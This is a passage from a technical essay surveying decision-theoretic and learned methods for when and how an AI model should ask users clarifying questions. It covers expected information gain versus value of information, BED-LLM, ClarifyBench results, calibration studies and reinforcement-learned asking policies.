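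A single answer can also raise entropy and still be very useful. Suppose the assistant is 99.5 per cent sure that the user doesn't need the subfolder and is about to delete it. The user replies, "I may have opened that last week," and the assistant lowers its confidence to 50 per cent. Entropy has risen from 0.05 bits to 1 bit, but deleting the subfolder would now lose 50 on average, while keeping it would lose only 0.5. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that such an answer is as informative as one that narrows the belief, because it reveals that the earlier belief was probably misleading. He measures the information in an answer as the expected gain, under the new belief, from switching from the old plan to the new best action. By that measure the reply is worth 49.5, though an assistant that judged its questions by entropy reduction would count it as a failure.

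### When the two measures agree

EIG and value of information are equal in one kind of decision, where the assistant's only action is to report a probability for each intent. Its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true intent (the *logarithmic scoring rule*). DeGroot shows that the best report is the assistant's actual belief and that the expected score is minus the entropy. An assistant that reports 50/50 on the archive name scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. After a true answer, it reports certainty and scores 0. The answer improves the decision by 1, which equals the question's EIG in bits.

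*Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) shows that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the decision is which probabilities to report. A blog post with the same title sets out the steps. An honest report must get the best expected score, and the score may depend only on the true state and the probability the report gave to it. If the score is also smooth enough, it must be a constant A times the logarithm of that probability, plus a term that the report can't influence. The expected gain from an experiment is then A × EIG. These conditions are reasonable for a scientist who publishes an estimate for others to use. They don't fit an assistant that cleans up a folder, because it reports no probabilities and its user cares about what happens to the files.

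EIG and the one-step rule agree less closely when the task is to identify one item and every wrong guess costs the same. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a belief is its highest probability. Suppose an assistant has to guess which of 16 equally likely animals the user has in mind. "Is it a mammal?" splits them eight and eight, and "Is it the giraffe?" splits them one and fifteen. The mammal question has a much higher EIG, at 1 bit against 0.34, but the two questions are equal under the one-step rule. With either question, the assistant can guess a different animal after a yes than after a no, so its overall chance of being right rises from 1/16 to 2/16.

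Four even splits identify the animal with certainty, while four questions about single animals raise the chance of a correct guess only to 5/16. An assistant that could value the whole sequence of questions would therefore choose the even splits, as it would if it were reducing uncertainty. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all remaining solutions are equally likely and the number of possible answers is fixed, the question with the highest EIG divides the solutions into groups of equal size.

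That makes guessing games such as 20 Questions a poor way to tell the two measures apart, although researchers often use them. Both Kobalczyk and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues test their methods on 20 Questions. A good score is evidence that a system keeps track of its belief and asks questions that narrow it down. But no mistake in the game is worse than another, so a system that ignores stakes can score just as well. If the one-step rule did worse than EIG, that would also be little evidence about stakes, since the rule can't distinguish the mammal question from the giraffe question. To separate the measures, a task needs to include both minor and serious mistakes, as the folder example does.

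### Information gain and the decision to stop

EIG is never negative, and it is positive whenever some answer could change the assistant's belief. An assistant that asked whenever EIG was positive would stop only when it was certain or had no informative questions left. It also can't subtract the burden of asking from EIG, as it does from the value of information, because bits and minutes of the user's time are on different scales. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that systems that choose questions by EIG often keep asking until they reach a fixed budget or a confidence threshold.

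Suppose we subtract 0.2 for each question asked about the folder. The table compares never asking, asking the questions with the highest expected information gain (EIG) first under two different question limits, and asking only when a question's net value is positive.

| Procedure | Asks about | Expected loss from mistakes | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | Nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
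| EIG, one question | Name | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| EIG, two questions | Name and subfolder | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Net value | Subfolder | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With a budget of one question, EIG does worse than never asking, but with a budget of two it gets most of the improvement that the net-value rule achieves. So a larger budget can be a decent remedy when the user has few things to clarify and questions take little effort to answer. If there were twenty archive names to settle, the user would have to answer questions about all of them before the assistant asked about the subfolder.

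An *entropy threshold* lets the assistant stop asking once its remaining uncertainty is low enough. At the start, the two details together have 1.286 bits of uncertainty. If the threshold is between 0.286 and 1.286 bits, the assistant asks about the name and stops. A lower threshold makes it ask both questions, and a higher one makes it ask neither. No threshold makes it ask only about the subfolder, so the best total the assistant can reach with this rule is 0.40.

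DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, studied this kind of stopping rule for several measures of uncertainty, and suggested basing the measure on the losses when the possible actions and their losses are known. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, similarly define the uncertainty of a belief as the utility a decision maker loses by not knowing everything. By that measure, the uncertainty in the folder example is 0.05 for the name and 0.95 for the subfolder. An assistant that asked only when the answer would reduce this uncertainty by more than 0.2 would make the right choice for both details. But this is the value-of-information rule again, and it needs the utilities that using entropy was supposed to avoid.

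The remaining fix is to set a *value per bit*, which converts EIG into utility so that the assistant can subtract the cost of asking. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recommends subtracting the costs of experiments when they vary, and Kobalczyk and colleagues score each question by its EIG minus its expected cost. In the folder example, the assistant asks both questions if the value per bit is above about 0.70, only the question about the name if it is between 0.20 and 0.70, and neither if it is below 0.20. To match the real benefits, a bit about the name would have to be worth 0.05 and a bit about the subfolder about 3.3, which is 66 times as much.

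A constant price per bit of information is exactly right for an assistant that reports probabilities and is scored by the logarithmic rule. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that when this score is multiplied by a constant, the constant is the price of a bit. A constant price can also work reasonably well for a narrow service in which every mistake does about the same harm. The harm varies much more for an assistant with access to a user's files, where a mistake could result in anything from an odd file name to a lost thesis.

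### The case for information gain

The calculations above all assumed known losses. Bernardo's case for EIG starts from the observation that scientists usually don't have a clear idea of the utility of their results. Assistants have the same problem, and using a wrong utility can lead to a worse decision than using none. Suppose the assistant estimates the loss from wrongly deleting the subfolder as 2, when it is really 100. Its expected loss from deleting without asking is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 loss from asking a question, so it deletes the subfolder. The true expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. An assistant that used EIG to choose how to use a budget of two questions would have asked about the subfolder.

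EIG is also easier to set up. The assistant must predict how users with different intents would reply, but it doesn't have to list possible actions and score each one against each intent. This matters most at the start of an open-ended task, when the assistant may not yet know what its options are.

Lindley applied his measure to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An assistant that works for the same person for years, unlike one with a single task, is partly in this situation. The answer about the archive name is worth only 0.05 today, but if it shows how the user likes to name things, it brings the same benefit with every archive. After five archives, the total benefit exceeds the 0.2 lost by asking. An assistant that could foresee those archives could include them in the value of information. In practice it rarely knows which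 decisions will come up, so general knowledge of the user is a plausible substitute. The weakness is that EIG weights every bit equally, even though some facts about a person come up every day and others never do.

EIG can also help where the one-step rule stops too early. In the flexible ticket example, the time of day and the airport were each worth nothing alone but worth 4 together. Each has an EIG of 1 bit, so an assistant that follows EIG with a budget of two questions asks both and buys the right fixed ticket. DeGroot proves that the expected information from two answers equals the expected information from one plus what the other is expected to add afterwards. This holds for utility as well as entropy, although earlier writers had treated it as special to Shannon's measure. For the ticket, the sums are 0 + 4 in utility and 1 + 1 in bits. Because the first answer already counts as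 1 bit under EIG, the assistant has a reason to ask for it even though it has no utility until the second answer arrives.

EIG therefore seems reasonable for getting to know a user, or for a task in which all mistakes are about equally bad. It is a poor choice for a single task with one irreversible step. In that case, even a rough estimate of the losses would probably help the user more than having none, as long as the assistant doesn't seriously underestimate the harm.

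### Questions that are better for every decision

Sometimes one question is at least as good as another whatever the utilities are. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if it lets a decision maker achieve every pattern of risk that the other allows. By Blackwell's theorem, this is true if and only if one could produce the second experiment's results from the first's, adding random noise if necessary but learning nothing more about the truth. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the comparison to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

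"What time do you have to be in London?" is more informative in this sense than "Do you have to be there before noon?" because the assistant can work out the yes or no from the time. Likewise, an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time is more informative than one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because reversing one in eight of the better answers at random gives answers that are right 80 per cent of the time. In such cases EIG and value of information can't rank the questions in opposite orders. DeGroot notes that the more informative experiment has at least as much expected information for every starting belief and every measure that comes from a decision problem.

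This guarantee applies to the average. DeGroot gives an example with two possible states of the world, in which an exact measurement identifies the true state a third of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. A cruder version, which reports only whether the measurement is above a certain value, always reveals a little. If the two states are equally likely, the exact measurement has an EIG of 0.33 bits and the cruder version 0.08. The exact measurement is at least as good for every decision, even though it usually reveals nothing.

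The comparison also leaves out the burden that a question puts on the user. A user may find "before noon?" easier to answer than a request for an exact time, so the easier question can have the higher net value. If the more informative question is no more burdensome, the assistant can rule out the other without knowing any utilities. But many pairs of questions can't be ranked this way. For example, the assistant can't infer from an archive's name whether the user needs the subfolder, or vice versa. Neither question is better for every decision, so the assistant can choose between them only by considering how bad each mistake would be.

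## Building an explicit belief about what the user wants

The flight examples so far had at most four possible intents, each with a probability. A real request can leave ten details open, each with three plausible options, which makes 59,049 combinations. Even that list would miss a user who will take any airline except the one that lost her suitcase. Nobody can list every intent a person might express in natural language, so an assistant can't start from the complete list that the formulas assume.

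Researchers therefore use a language model to supply the possible intents and usually most of their probabilities. The belief is still explicit in a limited sense, although relying on a model seems to defeat the purpose of an explicit rule. The intents and probabilities are written down, a fixed formula turns them into a decision, and a person can change a probability and see whether the decision changes. The probabilities can still be wrong, and their quality depends on what a method takes from the model and what it replaces with its own rule.

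### Stated probabilities over a given list

The most direct method is to give the model a list of possible intents and have it output a probability for each. Dong and colleagues do this in a guessing game with 100 animals and in a diagnosis task with 15 diseases, where the model starts from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient. In their flight task, the model receives a user's flight choices from five earlier rounds and has to infer how much the user cares about eight features, such as price and number of stops.

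Dong and colleagues use separate prompts to get the probability of each answer and the belief that would follow it, so the new beliefs may not average out to the old one. Suppose the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the user wanting the morning flight and 30 per cent to the evening flight, and the candidate question is "Do you have an appointment that afternoon?" The model predicts that 80 per cent of users who want the morning flight would say yes, as would 10 per cent of those who want the evening flight. The probability of a yes is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

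These numbers determine what the assistant should believe after each answer. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability of the morning flight to 0.56 / 0.59, or about 95 per cent, and a no lowers it to 0.14 / 0.41, or about 34 per cent. If the model instead gave 90 per cent after a yes and 50 per cent after a no, the average, weighted by the probability of each answer, would be about 74 per cent, not the original 70.

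Using Bayes' rule would remove this inconsistency and save calls to the model. But prompting again lets the model use everything the user wrote, including the extra details in a reply like "Yes, at two, and I hate Gatwick." During planning, the simulated replies are just options from a short list, so they have no extra details. A program could therefore apply Bayes' rule while it compares questions and prompt the model for a fresh belief only when the real reply arrives.

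The bigger limitation is that the method needs a list of the possibilities. An animal-guessing game or a clinic with 15 known diagnoses has such a list, but most requests to an assistant don't. An intent that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no answer from the user can raise it.

### A few weighted hypotheses

If there is no list of possible intents, the model can write one. In REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues represent the belief as a small set of weighted hypotheses about the user's intent. A hypothesis can describe the whole intent ("wants to arrive before noon, at any airport, as cheaply as possible"), or the intent can be split into parts treated as independent, each with its own weights.

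Splitting makes the belief much smaller. Ten details with three options each need 30 probabilities instead of 59,049, and the belief covers combinations that the model would never have listed. But the assistant can no longer use an answer about one detail to learn about the others. Suppose half the users travel for work and want a morning flight with a flexible ticket, and the other half want neither. With whole hypotheses, the assistant could infer the flexible ticket once a user has said "morning". With a split belief, it would still put the flexible ticket at 50 per cent and might ask about it. So splitting suits unrelated details, such as the archive name and the old subfolder, while whole hypotheses are better for details that share a cause.

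Some methods produce explicit numbers that don't represent a belief about what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare REVOIR with a method that samples several possible next steps from the model and takes a vote. If most of the samples are questions, a second prompt picks the best one to ask. The vote shares are easy to log, but they describe only what the model tends to do. They don't include the user's possible intents, so they can't be used to calculate the value of an answer.

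### Sampling intents and discarding those that don't fit

A list written at the start of a conversation can soon be out of date. BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, rebuilds its list at every turn. Each turn has five steps, shown here with the settings for the game of 20 Questions:

1. The model writes a list of about 15 possible intents. The program then checks each one against the conversation. If the model thinks that a user with that intent would have given one of the actual answers with a probability below 0.2, the program discards the intent. All the remaining intents get the same probability.
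2. The model proposes 15 questions with a fixed set of answers. The prompt tells it to look for questions that divide the list roughly evenly.
3. For each question and each intent, the program obtains the model's probabilities for the possible answers. It uses them to estimate the question's expected information gain (EIG).
4. The program asks the question with the highest EIG.
5. It adds the user's answer to the conversation and returns to the first step. Intents from the old list that fit the new answer stay on it.

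Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player must identify a famous person and already knows that he is male and was born in the twentieth century. The candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if the player knew who the person was, so the question's EIG is 0.80. "Is this person an artist?" gains only 0.15 bits, because it divides the candidates unevenly and the answer is often debatable even when the person is known. Asking whether he was born in the nineteenth century gains nothing.

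Fifteen intents can be enough even if they don't cover everything a user could want, because the program only needs to rank the questions correctly, which is easier than measuring their EIG exactly. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, ten intents put five candidate questions in the same order as 85 intents did.

### Why the conversation in the prompt is not enough

Choudhury and colleagues found two problems with the much simpler method of putting the conversation in the prompt and sampling intents from the model without checking them. First, the samples can contradict the conversation. After the conversation had established that the person to be guessed was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Second, the samples are too similar. When the researchers drew 200 names separately, most were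 those of a handful of very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore has the model write the names as one list, so that each new name can differ from the earlier ones.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. First, good questions each reveal something different, so the model has to combine many unrelated facts. Second, those facts are specific to one user. Examples in a prompt seem to help a model mainly by showing which familiar task it faces, and the model couldn't have learned a stranger's preferences in training.

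The filter is a cruder update than Bayes' rule, however. Suppose two equally probable intents remain, and the user's answer had a probability of 0.95 under one and 0.25 under the other. Bayes' rule would give them about 79 and 21 per cent. The filter keeps both at 50 per cent, because 0.95 and 0.25 are both above the threshold of 0.2. The model's opinion also still affects the belief through its choice of names, even though each name gets the same probability. If the model lists twelve Europeans and three others, the belief gives an 80 per cent probability that the person is European.

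### Intent first or answer first

Calculating EIG requires a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to each combination of intent and answer. An assistant can build it in two ways, which give the same result if the probabilities are consistent. For example, to find the chance that a user wants the morning flight and says yes to the question about the appointment, it can multiply the chance that a user wants that flight by the chance that a user who wants it says yes. It can also multiply the chance of a yes by the chance that a user who says yes wants that flight.

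With a language model, the two products can differ. In the earlier example, starting with the intent gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If we start with the answer instead, the model might estimate a 50 per cent chance of a yes, then a 90 per cent chance that a user who said yes wants the morning flight. That gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The estimates come from separate prompts, and nothing in the model forces them to be consistent.

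BED-LLM starts with the intent. Choudhury and colleagues argue that the order should depend on which probabilities one trusts more. In either order, the program only samples from the first distribution, but it needs full probabilities from the second. If it starts with the intent, it needs probabilities for only a few short answers, such as yes and no. If it starts with the answer, it needs probabilities for intents, and an intent might be a paragraph about someone's taste in films. A model spreads its probability over thousands of ways to write such a paragraph, so the entropy would largely measure uncertainty about the wording. Starting with the answer could work better when answers are long and open-ended but there are few possible intents.

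Another disadvantage of starting with the answer is that the assistant's present belief can change with the question it is considering, even though what the user wants can't depend on a question that nobody has asked yet. This happens because the assistant gets its present belief by averaging over the answers to that question.

### Which parts of BED-LLM matter

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions with three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and a mixed set of things. The player never saw the lists of targets. A separate language model knew the target and answered the questions. The researchers also tested versions of BED-LLM with one part changed. The table shows how often each version had the right answer at the end of the game, averaged over six models.

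| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| Picks the least predictable answer instead of the highest EIG | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Splits the list evenly, one fixed answer per intent | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Starts with the answer, then the intent | 61% | 39% | 28% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions without a calculation | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 44% | 41% | 34% |
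| Model asks directly | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| BED-LLM without the filtered belief | 33% | 29% | 18% |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. Across the eighteen combinations behind this table, the gain is about 40 points. The gain remained when a different model answered the questions. In a longer version with 50 questions, the gap narrowed as the other methods caught up on the easier targets.

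The last row is the most informative. This version calculates EIG exactly as BED-LLM does, but it uses whatever intents the model suggests from the conversation. On average it did slightly worse than having the model ask directly, so calculating EIG correctly did not help when the belief was bad. Part of the loss may come from the final guess, which also depends on the belief.

A good list of intents wasn't enough either. The model succeeded far less often when it had to pick the most informative question itself, from the same kinds of candidates, than when the program did the arithmetic. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at this. The first two rows also support using the full EIG. Ignoring how unpredictable the answer would be for a known intent lowered performance by 13 points on average and saved no model calls, since the program already has the probabilities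 it needs.

BED-LLM predicts an answer from the intent alone, without the earlier conversation. Adding the conversation to the prompt lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and targets. If the intent already contains everything relevant, the extra text can only distract the model. An assistant with a narrower hypothesis, such as "wants the morning flight", would still need the conversation, because other facts about the user affect the answer.

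The calculation also takes longer than direct prompting. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours instead of 26 minutes. Starting with the answer took over 41 hours because the program had to evaluate complete descriptions of intents for every possible answer.

### Film preferences

Inferring film taste is closer to an assistant's usual work than guessing an animal, because there is no list of possible tastes and one person's taste can be described in many ways. Choudhury and colleagues took the film ratings of 200 real people and had one model write a paragraph about each person's taste and another play that person. The assistant could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and then had to recommend ten films. It represented its belief as a list of only about five possible taste profiles.

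The model playing the user rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the profile. BED-LLM received higher ratings than direct prompting, but its lead was smaller than in 20 Questions. The lead was clearest when the model asking the questions and the model answering them were of different kinds. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement over direct prompting. Because the ratings came from a model reading a summary, they show that BED-LLM recovered more of a written profile, but not that the 200 people would have enjoyed the films.

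### Sampling solutions instead of intents

Active Task Disambiguation, a method from Kobalczyk and colleagues, samples possible solutions to the task instead of describing the user. If someone asks for a program without saying how it should treat empty input, the model writes several programs that satisfy everything the user has said. The model then proposes questions that tell these programs apart, and the method picks the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG) after subtracting any penalty for asking. The answer becomes a new requirement, and the model writes new programs that satisfy it.

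The idea relies on the model being better at solving problems than at asking about them. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that the text used to train language models contains relatively few clarifying questions. They also give every sampled solution the same probability, because a model's own preferences at best reflect those of the average user, and clarification matters most for users who differ from the average. They found that choosing questions this way worked better than asking the model directly for a good question, both in 20 Questions and in writing code.

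One advantage of sampling solutions is that the assistant could deliver any of the samples. It may also be able to check a requirement without relying on the model's opinion, for example by running a program on a test case. But two programs can look different and do the same thing, and a question that distinguishes between them is useless to the user. Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about the code's output rather than about the code itself.

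Kobalczyk and colleagues also assume that each solution fixes a single true answer to every question. They treat wrong answers and "I don't know" as noise and don't model them. Choudhury and colleagues consider the method a variant of the even split in the table above. Their own version of that split, which uses BED-LLM's filtered list, did far better on 20 Questions than Kobalczyk and colleagues had reported. The quality of the list may therefore matter at least as much as the formula that picks the question.

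### The blanks in a tool call

An assistant that books flights or sends messages acts through *tools*, which are functions with named parameters. A flight tool might require a date, a cabin class and a choice between refundable and non-refundable. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) build the belief over these parameters. The tool's definition specifies which values each parameter can take, so for many parameters the model doesn't have to invent the possibilities.

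Building an explicit belief about what the user wants can reveal that a request is clearer or vaguer than it sounds. In their 2025 preprint, Suri and colleagues give the example of a user with two contacts named Alex who asks the assistant to "call Alex from work". Only one Alex has a work number, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. "Text Maya" sounds clear, but Maya has two numbers.

In this method, the model first drafts possible tool calls and marks any parameter that the request leaves open. A parameter with a value gets a probability of 1. An open parameter with a finite number of options gets 1 divided by that number, and one with unlimited options gets 0.0001. The program multiplies these values to score the call. If the user has given the date but left open three cabin classes and two refund options, the score is 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The reply "not business class" leaves two cabins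 and raises the score to 1/4. If the score is high enough, the assistant makes the call. Otherwise, the model drafts questions about the open parameters, and the program estimates how much each answer would raise the probability of the best call.

Suri and colleagues say that this separates uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model. The distinction is useful because only the first calls for asking the user. A model can be unsure about a clear request because it lacks knowledge, and Kobalczyk and colleagues make the same point about hard problems. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes incomplete requests from gaps in the model's knowledge.

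But the model still decides which parameters count as open. If the user says "London" and the model fills in Heathrow, the belief gives Heathrow a probability of 1, which hides the guess. Suri and colleagues themselves note that language models often invent missing values like this. Giving the open options equal probabilities also describes most users poorly. If nine out of ten travellers want economy, giving each of three cabins a probability of one third will make the assistant ask too often. A seat parameter with 180 options makes a call look very uncertain even if the user doesn't care where they sit.

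The rule is a restricted version of value of information. A call is worth 1 if it matches the user's intent and 0 otherwise, so a wrong seat counts as much as a wrong date. The penalty for a question grows with the number of earlier questions about the same parameter, so the first question about each parameter has no penalty. The assistant stops asking when the best question scores less than a tenth of the probability of the best call.

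Suri and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyBench, a benchmark of tasks involving documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. They created many of the ambiguous requests by taking successful tool calls, hiding up to three values and having a model rewrite the request without them. A simulated user then answered the assistant's questions. The table shows the results for ambiguous requests, including the share of tool calls with all the right parameters.

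| Method | GPT-4o: right calls | GPT-4o: questions | Qwen2.5-14B: right calls | Qwen2.5-14B: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, with the option to ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 40.3% | 1.78 |
| Prompting to look for ambiguities first | 54.3% | 2.07 | 52.5% | 1.89 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 43.0% | 2.45 |
| Prompting with details of the tools | 55.7% | 2.56 | 51.1% | 2.07 |
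| Belief over parameters | 59.7% | 1.39 | 54.6% | 1.41 |

The gains of "7–39%" that Suri and colleagues report are relative. With GPT-4o, the lead is 4 to 17 percentage points. Most of the 17-point improvement over plain prompting doesn't require an explicit belief, since adding details of the tools to the prompt brings 13 of those points. With Qwen2.5-14B, the lead over the best prompting method is only 2 points, which could easily be chance on 213 ambiguous requests, given how much results varied from task to task.

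The reduction in questions is more convincing. With GPT-4o, the method asked little more than half as many questions as a prompted model given the same tool details, and it still got more tool calls right. Some of the reduction comes from the penalty for repetition. In a smaller test, switching the penalty on cut questions on ambiguous requests by 18 per cent and barely changed the share of correct calls.

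The method asked 1.08 questions on average even when the request already contained everything the assistant needed, compared with 1.39 when the request was ambiguous. Other methods asked about twice as many questions on the complete requests, though none were needed. An explicit belief based on tool parameters evidently doesn't ensure that the assistant notices when a request is complete.

Active Task Disambiguation did poorly in this comparison, but Suri and colleagues had adapted it to use less text, which may have hurt its results. It also needed about 40 calls to the model per task. The method that uses a belief over parameters needed fewer than half as many because it doesn't sample complete solutions.

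### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A belief can be explicit and consistent but still badly calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on this, although it concerns biology, not users. Models received a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell type. They then saw up to 16 results from other experiments, one at a time, and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Exactly half the hypotheses were true.

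The main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. They would rate a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time, but the probabilities they stated were generally too low.

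The models also updated their beliefs too much. When Qwen3-30B, an untrained open model, answered without reasoning first, its updates were about eight times larger than the evidence justified. The leading models did better but still overreacted. The order of the evidence also affected the models' beliefs, although it shouldn't affect consistent ones. An assistant that overreacts to evidence would expect every answer to shift its belief a lot, so it would tend to overestimate the value of its questions.

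Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to state probabilities that would score well once the truth was known, and called the resulting models Ibis0. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, still overreacted strongly to single results. Another version had a worse score but updated by almost the right amount. Checking only whether an assistant's probabilities are accurate on average could therefore miss a fault in how it responds to answers.

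Igoe and colleagues then tested whether better calibration leads to better choices. They gave a model a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, and asked it to pick which result to see first. This closely resembles choosing which question to ask a user. The table shows how much the first choice reduced uncertainty.

| How the experiment was chosen | Information gained |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 bits |
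| Any model prompted to choose directly | 0.062 bits at most |
| Ibis0 with calculated EIG, outcomes drawn from past data | 0.131 bits |
| Ibis0 with calculated EIG, outcomes from a trained simulator | 0.155 bits |

Ibis0 was better calibrated than the other models, but it did no better than they did when it simply had to name an experiment. Its probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate EIG. In the 20 Questions tests, models also chose poorly from a list of candidate questions when they had to rely on their own judgement. The Ibis0 comparison included some of the strongest models of 2026, so the 20 Questions result probably wasn't just due to weak models.

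The size of the advantage is less certain. Igoe and colleagues measured information gained with a version of Ibis0, which favours choices based on Ibis0's own beliefs. When they instead measured how quickly the choices led to the right conclusion, the calculation with simulated outcomes was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. In the drug experiments, the best calculated and prompted choices tied even on information gained. The main comparison also used calculated EIG only with Ibis0, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with a badly calibrated model.

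Calibrating an assistant this way would be harder, because Igoe and colleagues had 96,000 training examples with known answers, while a developer would need records of what users turned out to want. Adjusting the model's stated probabilities afterwards calibrated it about as well without retraining, but also required known answers. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept much of its calibration but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every area were true. Users' preferences are rarely so evenly divided, and the proportions probably change between tasks.

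## Asking policies learned from outcomes

Language models often state probabilities that contradict one another or shift too much after each answer. A developer can avoid this problem by using reinforcement learning to train an asking policy, which doesn't need the model to state probabilities.

### Why the best-scoring policy would ask at the right moments

The argument for this approach has three premises: the training reward is the utility of the outcome minus a penalty for asking, training covers the users and tasks the assistant will later encounter, and training finds the policy with the highest average reward. If all three hold, the policy asks exactly when the expected benefit of asking exceeds the penalty, plans several questions ahead, and needs no explicitly stated belief.

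In symbols, training tries to maximise

average over users and conversations of [ U(θ, a) − cost of asking × number of questions ]

Suppose 1,000 simulated users ask for a flight to London on Friday, of whom 700 want the morning flight and 300 the evening flight. The tickets have the same values as in the earlier example, and asking a question lowers the score by 1. With non-refundable tickets, booking the morning flight at once scores 1 on average, and asking first scores 9. With exchangeable tickets, the averages are 9.4 and 9. The highest-scoring policy therefore asks when tickets are non-refundable and books at once when they are exchangeable, which matches the net-value rule. The proportion of users who want the morning flight affects the assistant's behaviour through the scores, without the assistant ever calculating it.

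The same reasoning applies at every later point in a conversation. The mix of intents among users who could have produced the exchange so far is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. If the policy chose an option that did worse on average for these users, switching to a better one would raise the total reward. So the best policy acts as if it had the correct belief, although that belief is never explicitly computed.

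Rewarding whole conversations also avoids the short-sightedness of the one-step rule. In the flexible ticket example, an assistant following that rule asks neither question and scores 6. Training on outcomes favours asking both questions, because conversations that include both score 8.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. The second premise is hard to satisfy because training builds the mix of simulated users into the policy. If 98 per cent of real users want the morning flight, a true answer about the non-refundable ticket is worth only 0.6, which is less than the cost of asking. The policy still asks these users because they write the same request as the simulated ones. Training also builds the cost of asking into the policy, unless the developer gives it to the model as an input.

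### What earlier methods reward

Chat models are usually trained on the judgments of people who compare two replies and mark the better one. These raters give clarifying questions little credit because they compare them with complete answers before seeing what the questions lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models tend to assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request. Researchers have tried to correct this by scoring a question on what happens after it.

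*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, uses three models. The Questioner, the model in training, receives a task such as recommending a good book. The Roleplayer answers its questions as a person with a written biography. The Oracle, GPT-4, sees the biography and writes an ideal reply. The Questioner holds ten conversations for each pairing of task and person, and *STaR-GATE* fine-tunes it on the conversation that makes the Oracle's reply most probable.

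This signal rewards useful questions but doesn't penalize asking. The program also fixes the length of each conversation at one to three rounds, so the Questioner learns what to ask but not whether to ask. When Andukuri and colleagues trained it only on the selected questions, it lost the ability to answer, so they had to train it on its own final replies too.

GPT-4 preferred the replies of the model trained for two rounds to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. Much of the improvement seems to have come from making better use of the simulated user's answers. When the original model wrote the final replies from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57 per cent of comparisons against its own earlier replies. The result also depended on the simulated user, falling to 65 and 62 per cent with two other models as the Roleplayer. This drop violates the second premise, modestly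 but clearly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi include direct answers among the options, so their model can also learn when to ask. They simulate several users who typed the same words but expect different answers. Each user replies to the model's question, the model gives its final answer, and a program counts how many users get what they expected. The program ranks the possible questions and the direct answer by this count, placing the direct answer first in a tie.

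The method penalizes asking only through the tie-break. A question that satisfies four users out of ten beats an answer that satisfies three, even if the difference matters little to them or all ten strongly dislike questions. Training then uses only the ranking of the replies, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The method also allows only one question per conversation.

The resulting Llama 2 model asked a question on 56 per cent of requests. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking equally often but at random. A separately trained classifier matched the labels 59 per cent of the time but led to slightly worse answers, so the labels may be a poor guide to when to ask. Some ambiguous requests aren't worth a question because the model can't use the reply, and a question sometimes helped the model answer a request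 that people considered clear.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, come closer to rewarding the outcome minus the cost. To score a reply, they simulate the next few turns of the conversation and calculate

reward = task success − penalty for words read and written + engagement score

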